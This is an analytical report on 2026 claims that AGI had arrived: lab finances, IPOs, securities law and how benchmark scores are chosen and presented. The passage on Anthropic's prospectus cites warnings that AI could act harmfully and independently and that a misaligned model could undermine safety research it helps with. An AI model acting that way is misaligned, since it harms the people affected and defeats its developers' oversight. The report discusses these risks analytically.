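OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to the AGI era just over four months after the clause disappeared. The clause more plausibly discouraged loose talk about AGI than kept OpenAI quiet altogether, because for most of its life it rewarded OpenAI for reaching AGI, and Microsoft feared that OpenAI would claim it too soon. While the clause was in force, a casual remark from Brockman could have started a dispute with Microsoft over billions of dollars. By September he could use the word without any contractual consequences.

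By September, OpenAI owed Microsoft its payments whether or not it claimed to have reached AGI, so escaping them was not its motive for making the claim that month. It still had customers, recruits and future shareholders to impress.

The clause also can't explain everyone's behaviour. Huang had no part in the contract, and he declared AGI in March, before the clause ended, and again in September. Brockman was already optimistic, saying in an earlier Big Technology interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that text models were "going to go to AGI". OpenAI's models had also improved since April, which would have made even an honest speaker more willing to claim AGI. Since several things changed at once, the timing alone does not show which prompted the claims.

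### Whether Astra qualifies

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, checked the claims against tests that researchers had proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It quotes Brockman as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and attributes the line to the Stratechery interview, but the published transcript does not contain it.

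The proposed tests measure very different things. In Turing's imitation game, a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. In the Coffee Test, usually credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, so any model without a body would fail. Nilsson's Employment Test, which asks whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do, is much closer to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. More recently, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, with success at eight or more counting as strong evidence of generality.

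Many of these tests have not been run on Astra. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. Astra's benchmark scores are easier to find but uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary software, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line tasks. Astra also achieved a near-perfect score on ARC Prize's benchmark in OpenAI's harness, but ARC Prize warned that even such a score would not prove AGI.

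The computer-use and command-line scores are more relevant to the charter's definition than the mathematics scores, because they come closer to measuring autonomous work. But they don't show whether the system outperforms people, as the definition requires. A score of 57.9% could be far above or far below what a skilled person would score on the same tasks.

Some researchers think AGI came years earlier. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that the language models of the time already qualified, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that to predict the next word in any text, a model has to learn a great deal about the world as well as grammar, and it can then attempt an open-ended range of tasks. On this view, a system can be general without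 being very good. The first large language models were already general, though barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Google also builds language models, but Agüera y Arcas's argument does little to help sell a new one, since it implies that any later announcement of AGI describes something that already existed.

Others, such as Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, think AGI has not arrived. Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet or use so much computing power to answer a simple query. But his objection is to how models learn, while OpenAI's charter defines AGI only by what a system can do, so a system could meet OpenAI's definition without meeting Bach's.

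Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research field, tried Astra and said that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. Working faster is one way of outperforming a person, so his description partly supports the AGI claim under the charter's definition. He also found that Astra lacked a creative spark. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI in general lacks creativity. But the AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra only formalized and verified it, so Goertzel could still be right about Astra.

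### Vague words and the people who use them

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that the AI industry benefits from words that have several related meanings (polysemy). Polysemy is usually innocent, but it becomes strategic when a speaker gains from one meaning and can fall back on another. In one version, which they call "glosslighting", a company uses a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, lets the public hear the familiar meaning, and retreats to the technical one if anybody objects.

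One of their examples is "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", a well-known paper on a technique that gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The paper leaves open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'", despite the claim in its title.

The history of the AGI clause fits the broader idea of strategic polysemy well. The 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as a system that could generate about $100 billion in profits, while readers of the charter would have taken it to mean a system that outperformed people at most work. An announcement of AGI would have meant different things to Microsoft's lawyers and to the public. Brockman's answer in September fits glosslighting less well, because when reporters pressed him he retreated to something even vaguer than the ordinary meaning. Siegler concluded that Brockman was treating AGI as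 a marketing term and had nothing to lose by doing so.

LaCroix and colleagues argue that polysemy can be strategic even when the speaker sincerely believes one of the meanings, as long as its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it. This makes their argument easier to support but limits what we can infer from it about motives. Vagueness would have helped OpenAI whether or not anyone there wanted "AGI" to stay vague.

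People disagreed about machine intelligence long before billions of dollars were at stake. Alan Turing proposed the imitation game in 1950 as a way around the question of what intelligence is. In the 1990s, when funding for AI was scarce, talk of building thinking machines could damage a researcher's reputation. "People thought you were a nutcase," Goertzel told Musser. Researchers had proposed at least seven kinds of test for machine intelligence by 2020, according to a survey at the AGI Society's conference that year. But fundraising has shaped the field's language from early on. LaCroix and colleagues point out that John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to win funding for a summer workshop.

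An old disagreement explains why AGI was vague at first, but not why it has stayed vague. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a figure when money depended on the definition, and the public learned of it only through a news report. Commercial interests may also have changed which way people stretch the term. Musser writes that researchers used to respond to each advance, such as a program that won at chess, by redrawing the boundary to keep machines on the other side. He argues that the frontier labs are now trying to get rid of the boundary.

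## Fundraising, share sales and the law on what companies may say

OpenAI no longer has a contractual reason to claim or deny AGI, but both it and Anthropic still have shares to sell. Their investors are paying mostly for profits they expect years from now, so a small change in what they believe about AGI can be worth more to a lab than a good year of sales.

### How a distant payoff enters a valuation

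In standard finance theory, an asset's price is the average of its possible future payments, weighted by probability and discounted for delay and risk (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*).

Suppose a lab has $20 billion in yearly revenue, and investors would pay ten times that, $200 billion, for its ordinary business. They also see a 5% chance that in ten years the lab will own an AGI system worth $20 trillion. If they want a 10% annual return, that system is worth $20 trillion divided by 1.1¹⁰, or $7.7 trillion, today. A 5% chance of that is worth $386 billion, almost twice as much as the ordinary business.

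| What investors believe (invented numbers) | Ordinary business | Chance of AGI | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200bn | $386bn | $586bn |
| Revenue doubles | $400bn | $386bn | $786bn |
| Chance of AGI rises from 5% to 8% | $200bn | $617bn | $817bn |
| AGI would come in 7 years instead of 10 | $200bn | $513bn | $713bn |

Raising investors' estimate of the chance of the payoff from 5% to 8% adds more to a lab's valuation than doubling its revenue would. Doubling revenue requires finding many more customers, while one impressive demonstration or interview might persuade investors to raise their estimate, and nobody could show afterwards that 8% had been wrong. Claiming to lead rivals also helps, because it raises the estimated chance that this lab gets the payoff.

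Some versions of AGI would be worth nothing to shareholders. Andrews and Farboodi point out that nobody would be left to collect returns after human extinction, and that extra money would be useless if everyone could already have whatever they wanted. If investors assigned half of the 5% to these outcomes, the AGI part of the price would fall to $193 billion.

An AI lab's high valuation can reflect fast growth in its ordinary business as well as the chance of AGI, so the probability of AGI can't be worked out from the valuation alone. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), which is vendor research, calculates that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion was 20.5 times the annual revenue rate the company stated in May. By the third quarter, sales growth had reduced that multiple to about 14.

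### What the labs earn and owe

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential buyers of its shares, on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarterly growth slowed to about 47%, from about 144% in the second quarter. Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company needs to grow much more.

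Whether Anthropic made money that quarter depends on the measure. Fortune reported an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a blogger who worries about AI risk, cites an earlier report of an "adjusted" operating margin of 11%. That would be a profit of about $1.8 billion. Adjusted figures leave out some costs, often including shares given to staff.

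The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but it is a poor measure of how the business is performing. Anthropic borrowed money through notes that convert into shares. When the company's value rises, the shares it owes the lenders are worth more, and accounting rules require it to record the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz explains an $80 billion loss in the original filing the same way, and adds that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

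OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in November. In June, it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In November, Brockman still said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

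In September, OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that investors showed less interest than the company expected, and that it now wants no more than $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

### How $70 billion became $50 billion

In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $70 billion. Annualised revenue is a projection of what a company would bring in over a year if sales continued at the pace of a recent period, often a month. On 8 October, Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the real figure was $50 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* attributes the lower figure to documents OpenAI shared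 with its backers, which the Financial Times had seen.

The gap came from sales through cloud companies. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Anthropic's model, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Suppose the cloud company keeps $30. The same sale would add $100 to Anthropic's revenue but only $70 to OpenAI's, though each lab would end up with $70. Mills reports that both methods comply with US accounting rules and that the choice depends on factors such as who controls the customer relationship.

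Someone had "grossed up" OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's method. Mills' sources said investors had wanted a like-for-like comparison. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) places more responsibility on OpenAI, reporting that the company itself had indicated $70 billion. These accounts are compatible, and neither shows how clearly OpenAI labelled the number when giving it to investors.

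$70 billion was arguably the fairer figure for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, but the public took it to be OpenAI's own revenue. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI wanted in September, investors would have paid 20 times revenue based on the higher figure and 28 times based on the lower one. AI shares fell on the news (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

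The correction took only weeks because the company's accounts existed and investors had copies. No set of accounts exists for the chance of AGI.

### Whether markets reward AI claims

Researchers usually test how news affects prices with an event study. They compare returns around many announcements with the returns they would expect without the news, hoping that unrelated news averages out. No published event study seems to isolate claims about AGI. Existing studies cover what companies say about using AI, or the release of new models.

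*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) studied 721 US companies outside the technology industries from 2016 to 2024. Li measured how much executives talked about current, in-house AI work in their prepared remarks on earnings calls, then checked employees' résumés to see how many held AI jobs. Companies whose executives talked more about this work had higher stock returns over the three days around the call. Li gives the effect as 0.25 "basis point" for each standard deviation of extra talk. That would be negligible, since a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so Li may have meant 0.25 percentage points. Over the following nine months to a year, the shares of companies that had talked about AI without hiring for it did worse.

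Li also found direct evidence that incentives change what executives say. After ChatGPT came out, companies whose chief executives had the most to gain from a rising share price increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than companies whose chief executives had the least to gain. AI hiring barely differed between the two groups.

Results from other countries conflict. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of Chinese companies, found that each extra point on its scale of AI rhetoric was associated with a return about 1.25% higher over a week. Where the claims were empty, a correction followed within 180 days. But Keil, Martin and Schiereck examined 526 AI announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024 in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* and found an average three-day return of −0.176%. Investors may have worried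 about the cost or expected more.

New models seem to affect some share prices. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used records of 380 trillion tokens (the small chunks of text that language models process) to track growth in AI use. They ranked companies' exposure to AI by how closely their share prices moved with that growth. In the five days around releases by frontier labs, shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjustment for other known influences on returns. The adjusted result is only weakly significant. The most exposed shares also did better in weeks without a major release, so much of their advantage did not come from launch news.

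Andrews and Farboodi come closest to measuring news about AGI, but they mainly study US government bonds. They reason that a safe bond pays the same whether or not any AI company succeeds, so a change in its price should reflect beliefs about the whole economy. They used 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. To see what chance would produce, they repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates.

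Bond yields, the returns that buyers earn, fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities. The researchers then split the releases by whether the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved earlier or later for the arrival of general AI. Yields fell significantly for the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier (p = 0.007 over the shorter of two windows, after correction for testing many bonds), but did not change significantly for the other 13.

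It is hard to say what those investors believed. Standard theory predicts that if they had expected AI to make everybody richer, they would have saved less and yields would have risen. A simple model would explain the fall in yields by lower expected growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity. In other models, good news can also lower yields, for example if AI enriches people who like to hold safe bonds. Andrews and Farboodi report that *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which builds on the same method, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

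The study also found no clear pattern in Nvidia's share price or the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It tested only releases, which come with a product people can try, so a boast in an interview might have a very different effect. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded during the study, so nobody could have measured the daily effect of their claims on their own share prices.

Even for a listed company, the effect of a single claim on the share price is hard to isolate. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), published by Brattle, a consultancy that works on lawsuits, gives the example of bad news at the chip maker Intel that lifts its rival AMD. An analyst who compares Intel with an index containing AMD will overstate Intel's fall, because the same news pushed the index up. The effect of Huang's September post about AGI is also hard to isolate, because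 he promised 400,000 more chips in the same post.

### The "deep hype" argument

Belsunces Gonçalves' theory of deep hype holds that promises of a distant AGI are nearly impossible to check, which is one reason they might keep attracting money without supporting evidence. Ordinary hype runs in shorter cycles, which end when a product disappoints and investors leave. AGI also has no fixed use, which helps its promoters. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts vague technologies with narrow ones such as insulin, whose makers have much less room to change the promise after a failure.

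In this account, AGI has to seem near enough that investors hurry, but far enough away that nobody can demand results yet. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that venture capitalists, who fund young companies in the hope of a few enormous successes, encourage founders to overpromise, and that shifting AGI dates "often reflect funding cycles".

The paper does not test that last claim. It lists forecasts by different people, including a 2011 estimate by DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, but does not compare the forecast dates with funding rounds. A proper test would follow the same forecasters over time and check whether their dates moved earlier just before they raised money. Ordinary companies may show a similar pattern. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) cites work by Anand and colleagues that found inflated AI claims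 concentrated immediately before companies issued shares.

One reply to the deep hype argument is that large investors do their own checks. Before Anthropic's filing, PitchBook (2026), a research company that serves professional investors, examined Anthropic's deal to rent computing power from SpaceX's xAI division, a direct competitor. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, and PitchBook estimated that an emergency move to another supplier would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. Li found that funds specialising in AI were less likely to hold companies that talked about AI without hiring to match. OpenAI also had to lower its price because investors were unenthusiastic.

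These checks work best on contracts, staff and revenue. An investor can read every contract a lab has signed and still have no good way to tell whether the chance of AGI is 5% or 8%. Some investors may not need to know, because they can profit by selling to a more optimistic buyer before the outcome is clear.

The stronger reply is that the labs also make predictions with dates, and some have come true. In October 2025, Altman announced a goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Secretive Astra AI Can Work for Days and Invent New Knowledge* (2026) reported in late August that Astra had met OpenAI's internal benchmark for one. This example is weaker because OpenAI both set and graded the test. A better example is a 2020 OpenAI paper on scaling laws, which predicted that larger models would keep improving. Competing companies then built larger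 models that did. Such successes make the labs' next few predictions harder to dismiss, but they are much weaker evidence for a $20 trillion payoff.

### What US law allows companies to say

US law forbids lying to investors whether or not a company is publicly traded. Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, bans false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors who sue must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the statement caused their loss.

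Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, is usually legally safe because courts reason that no sensible investor relies on it. In 2009, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a suit over JPMorgan Chase's general statements about its integrity and disciplined risk management. A company that said "AGI has arrived" without defining AGI would be hard to sue for much the same reason. Saying "Our model handles 90% of orders without human help" is riskier, because a court can find out whether it was true. The law therefore gives companies a reason to leave out specifics where readers most need them.

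The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies a "safe harbour" from private lawsuits over forecasts. Investors generally lose such a suit if the company identified the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. The safe harbour does not apply to lawsuits brought by the SEC. It covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it excludes IPOs. So Nvidia can use it for many of its forecasts, but Anthropic cannot use it for its IPO prospectus, and OpenAI, still a private company, cannot use it for Altman's prediction of AGI by the end of 2026.

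Prospectuses carry the strictest liability. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company must compensate buyers for losses from a material error or omission in its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, even if nobody meant to deceive. Directors and banks can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot. The SEC does not vouch for the contents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

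In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a prospectus is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it was formed. A lab that wrote "we believe we will build AGI by 2028" could face liability if it had hidden its own researchers' forecasts of a much later date.

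The law also restricts publicity before a company files publicly, to stop it from building demand before investors can read the prospectus. When Anthropic announced its confidential draft in June, it used Rule 135, which permits a bare notice of a planned offering. The notice is two short paragraphs long and contains no claims about AI. Another rule lets a private company keep publishing routine factual information for its customers during this period, but that rule does not cover forecasts.

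The SEC's cases on false AI claims have mostly concerned things that a company said its technology was already doing:

- In March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid $400,000 between them to settle charges that they had misdescribed their use of AI. Delphia had claimed to use clients' data in a machine-learning system for picking investments, which it had not done.
- In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors about how much human help its AI needed to take orders at drive-through restaurants. It imposed no fine.
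- In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $42 million for an app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases. Prosecutors alleged that contract workers overseas did the job and that the true automation rate was effectively zero.

None of these cases depended on a prediction of AGI. The SEC could check what the companies said against what their software did, which it could not do for a promise about 2030.

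### Anthropic's prospectus and its leaders' other statements

In its filing, Anthropic had to decide how to describe a danger that its leaders discuss openly. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Six weeks before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) carried a journalist's guess at how the lawyers would word the risk.

The prospectus warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside Anthropic share this concern, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The passages Nolan quotes give no odds, so a reader would not learn from them that the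 chief executive puts the chance of extinction at one in ten or higher.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot". By his reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI as a fairly ordinary engineering problem, because Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission and still sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains instead that the filing contains little about risks to anyone other than investors. That is partly because a prospectus is meant to tell buyers how they might lose money, as the law requires.

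The legal rules also make these warnings weaker evidence of what a company believes, even though admitting that AI might kill people seems to go against its interest. A company can be sued for leaving out a known risk, while adding one more warning to 94 pages of them does it little harm. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have included extinction even if its leaders had thought it very unlikely. Amodei's own estimate is better evidence of what he believes, because no rule required him to give a number.

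The filing is bolder about future abilities. Mowshowitz reports that its core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Amodei's public forecast that AGI "could come as early as 2026" committed him to very little. In the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors how it intends to make money, and those statements are subject to liability under Section 11. The plan is therefore stronger evidence of what Anthropic is trying to do, though it does not show that the plan will work. The risk section also describes the plan as a hazard. Claude already writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its safety research, and the company warns that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could undermine that work.

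## How companies choose the tests and measures that show progress

Test scores are the figures that do most to persuade people that AI is advancing. Before announcing a score, a lab chooses the benchmark, the harness (the software that runs the model on the test), the number of attempts, the version of the model and the rivals to show beside it. Even reasonable choices can change a score by tens of percentage points.

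### Benchmarks and attempts

A lab may drop a benchmark because its model did badly or because the test is no longer useful, as happened with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best score was 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU, presumably because scores had stopped rising. Replacing old tests is sensible, but it makes progress look steep, because launch announcements mostly feature tests that models have only recently begun to pass.

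Allowing extra attempts can raise a model's score a great deal. Willison quotes a result in which Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks in part of SRE-Bench within four attempts. The benchmark tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does. A model with a 70% chance of solving each task on a single attempt would also score 99.2%, because it would fail four independent attempts in a row only 0.8% of the time. Astra's single-attempt score could therefore have been as low as 70%. Four attempts are a fair test of what a hacker could do by trying repeatedly, but a customer who acts on the first answer needs the single-attempt score.

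### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of small two-dimensional games without instructions, so players must explore to work out the goal and rules. Scores depend on how many actions a model takes compared with the median for people who completed the level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the 99.9% score came from a harness called the Provider Adapter, and that Astra's best score in the standard harness was 62.7%.

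In the standard harness, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes, not its private reasoning from earlier turns. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning between turns and condenses the record when it gets too long. Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions as its rivals and 99.9% with the memory features OpenAI designed for it.

The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons:

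| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |

With the adapter, Astra did almost as well at low effort as at maximum effort, and it cost less to run than in the standard harness. Without the adapter, Astra needed more reasoning to make up for lost memory.

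OpenAI had objected to the standard harness five weeks before the launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored just 7.8%, even though it had solved open problems in mathematics. The harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and began dropping the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

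OpenAI stood to gain from a higher score, but its argument is sound because its products keep a model's earlier reasoning and human players remember what they were thinking. ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the standard harness, because a fair comparison between companies needs common conditions. It now reports both scores with clear labels.

The model and the harness both contributed to the 99.9% score, so the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far. The harness can't explain the rise in the standard score from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Sol also reached only 38.3% on the public games with memory settings like the adapter's.

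Readers had little to compare that score with. Willison noted that Anthropic's competing model, Claude Fable 5, had no published result on the benchmark. If Anthropic had published one from the standard harness, the fair comparison would have been with Astra's 62.7%.

### Picking the best of 27 versions

A company can also test many versions of a model and announce only the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into ratings much like those of chess players. The paper found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

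Even if all 27 variants were equally good, their ratings would differ, because each would depend on who happened to vote and what they asked. If this noise follows a bell curve, each variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does is 46%, and on average the highest-rated variant scores 2.0 standard deviations too high. If one standard deviation is 10 points, the company gains about 20 points by picking that variant, without improving anything. Picking the highest-rated of three would gain it about 8. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, and their ratings differed by 17 points.

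LMArena replied that its policy let any company test models privately and that it published ratings only for versions the company released. It also objected to the assumption that all variants are equally good. A company that picks the version people like best may have found a better product. Luck and improvement can both raise that version's rating, but only the improvement would still show in votes cast after the choice. The distortion therefore depends on how much of the published rating comes from earlier votes.

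The rating Meta advertised for Llama 4 Maverick came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released. LMArena updated its policies and said Meta should have made this clearer.

Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at Cohere, which sells language models and competes with the companies they criticised. Others came from universities, including Princeton and Stanford. Cohere could gain if people trusted the leaderboard less, but anyone can check the arithmetic of picking the best of several scores. The researchers' interests matter more for claims that outsiders can't easily check, such as how much private testing changed the real rankings.

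### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved under 2%. That day, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. The funding became controversial in January 2025, when a user on the forum LessWrong wrote that many of the mathematicians who supplied problems had not known about it.

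Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that a contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to be open. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions but had verbally agreed not to train models on them.

Epoch then published the terms, including OpenAI's ownership of the problems it had commissioned, and arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI had misreported the 25%, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems.

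Epoch's later results are a better check on whether OpenAI's access inflated its scores. For Tier 4, the hardest set, Epoch withheld the solutions to 20 of 48 problems from OpenAI, a sensible precaution given OpenAI's funding. When Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, the model solved 10 of those 20 problems, but only 5 of the 28 whose solutions OpenAI had. The opposite pattern would have been more likely if OpenAI had trained the model on the answers, so the result is evidence against cheating, at least for that model.

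### OpenAI's case for perplexity

Pretraining loss does not depend on a game harness or the number of attempts. In September 2026, Amodei called for labs to slow down together, but KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that it remained unclear how to measure their speed. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

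*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is calculated, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives "chocolate" a 50% chance, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If it gives 25%, the loss is 1.39. The pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text.

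OpenAI measured loss on part of its own source code, because none of its models had seen it in training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is equivalent to raising the probability a model typically gives the correct token from 37% to 47%. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that an unreleased model from November reached 0.732.

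Pachocki argued that loss could summarise a broad range of abilities in one number, and that it does not hit a ceiling as easily as an ordinary benchmark. Labs can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it might give early signs of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Pachocki suggested that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

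According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI linked a loss of about 0.76 to its groundbreaking results in mathematics and forecast "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. The loss range makes this more specific than most AGI forecasts, but "transformative" is vague enough to give OpenAI a lot of discretion in judging whether it was right.

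OpenAI's pretraining loss barely fell for years and then dropped sharply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggested that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of ordinary research then produced gains all at once. If so, the faster decline may not continue into 2027.

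Others questioned the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that scores depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a passage is 30, its average loss per token is 1.0 when the tokenizer makes 30 tokens and 1.2 when it makes 25 longer ones. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz noted a concern that the graph might not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train on more code, which could inflate their results on a test made of code.

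Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on both points. He measured the loss of 19 models that anyone can download, corrected for their tokenizers, and found that his main result changed little whether he used code, web pages or other text. That doesn't settle the question for OpenAI's models, but it makes the choice of code less worrying.

### Anthropic's reply

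In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), called Pachocki's post a valuable contribution and presented Anthropic's own curve. According to 机器之心, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Three unreleased models from August, September and November scored 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225.

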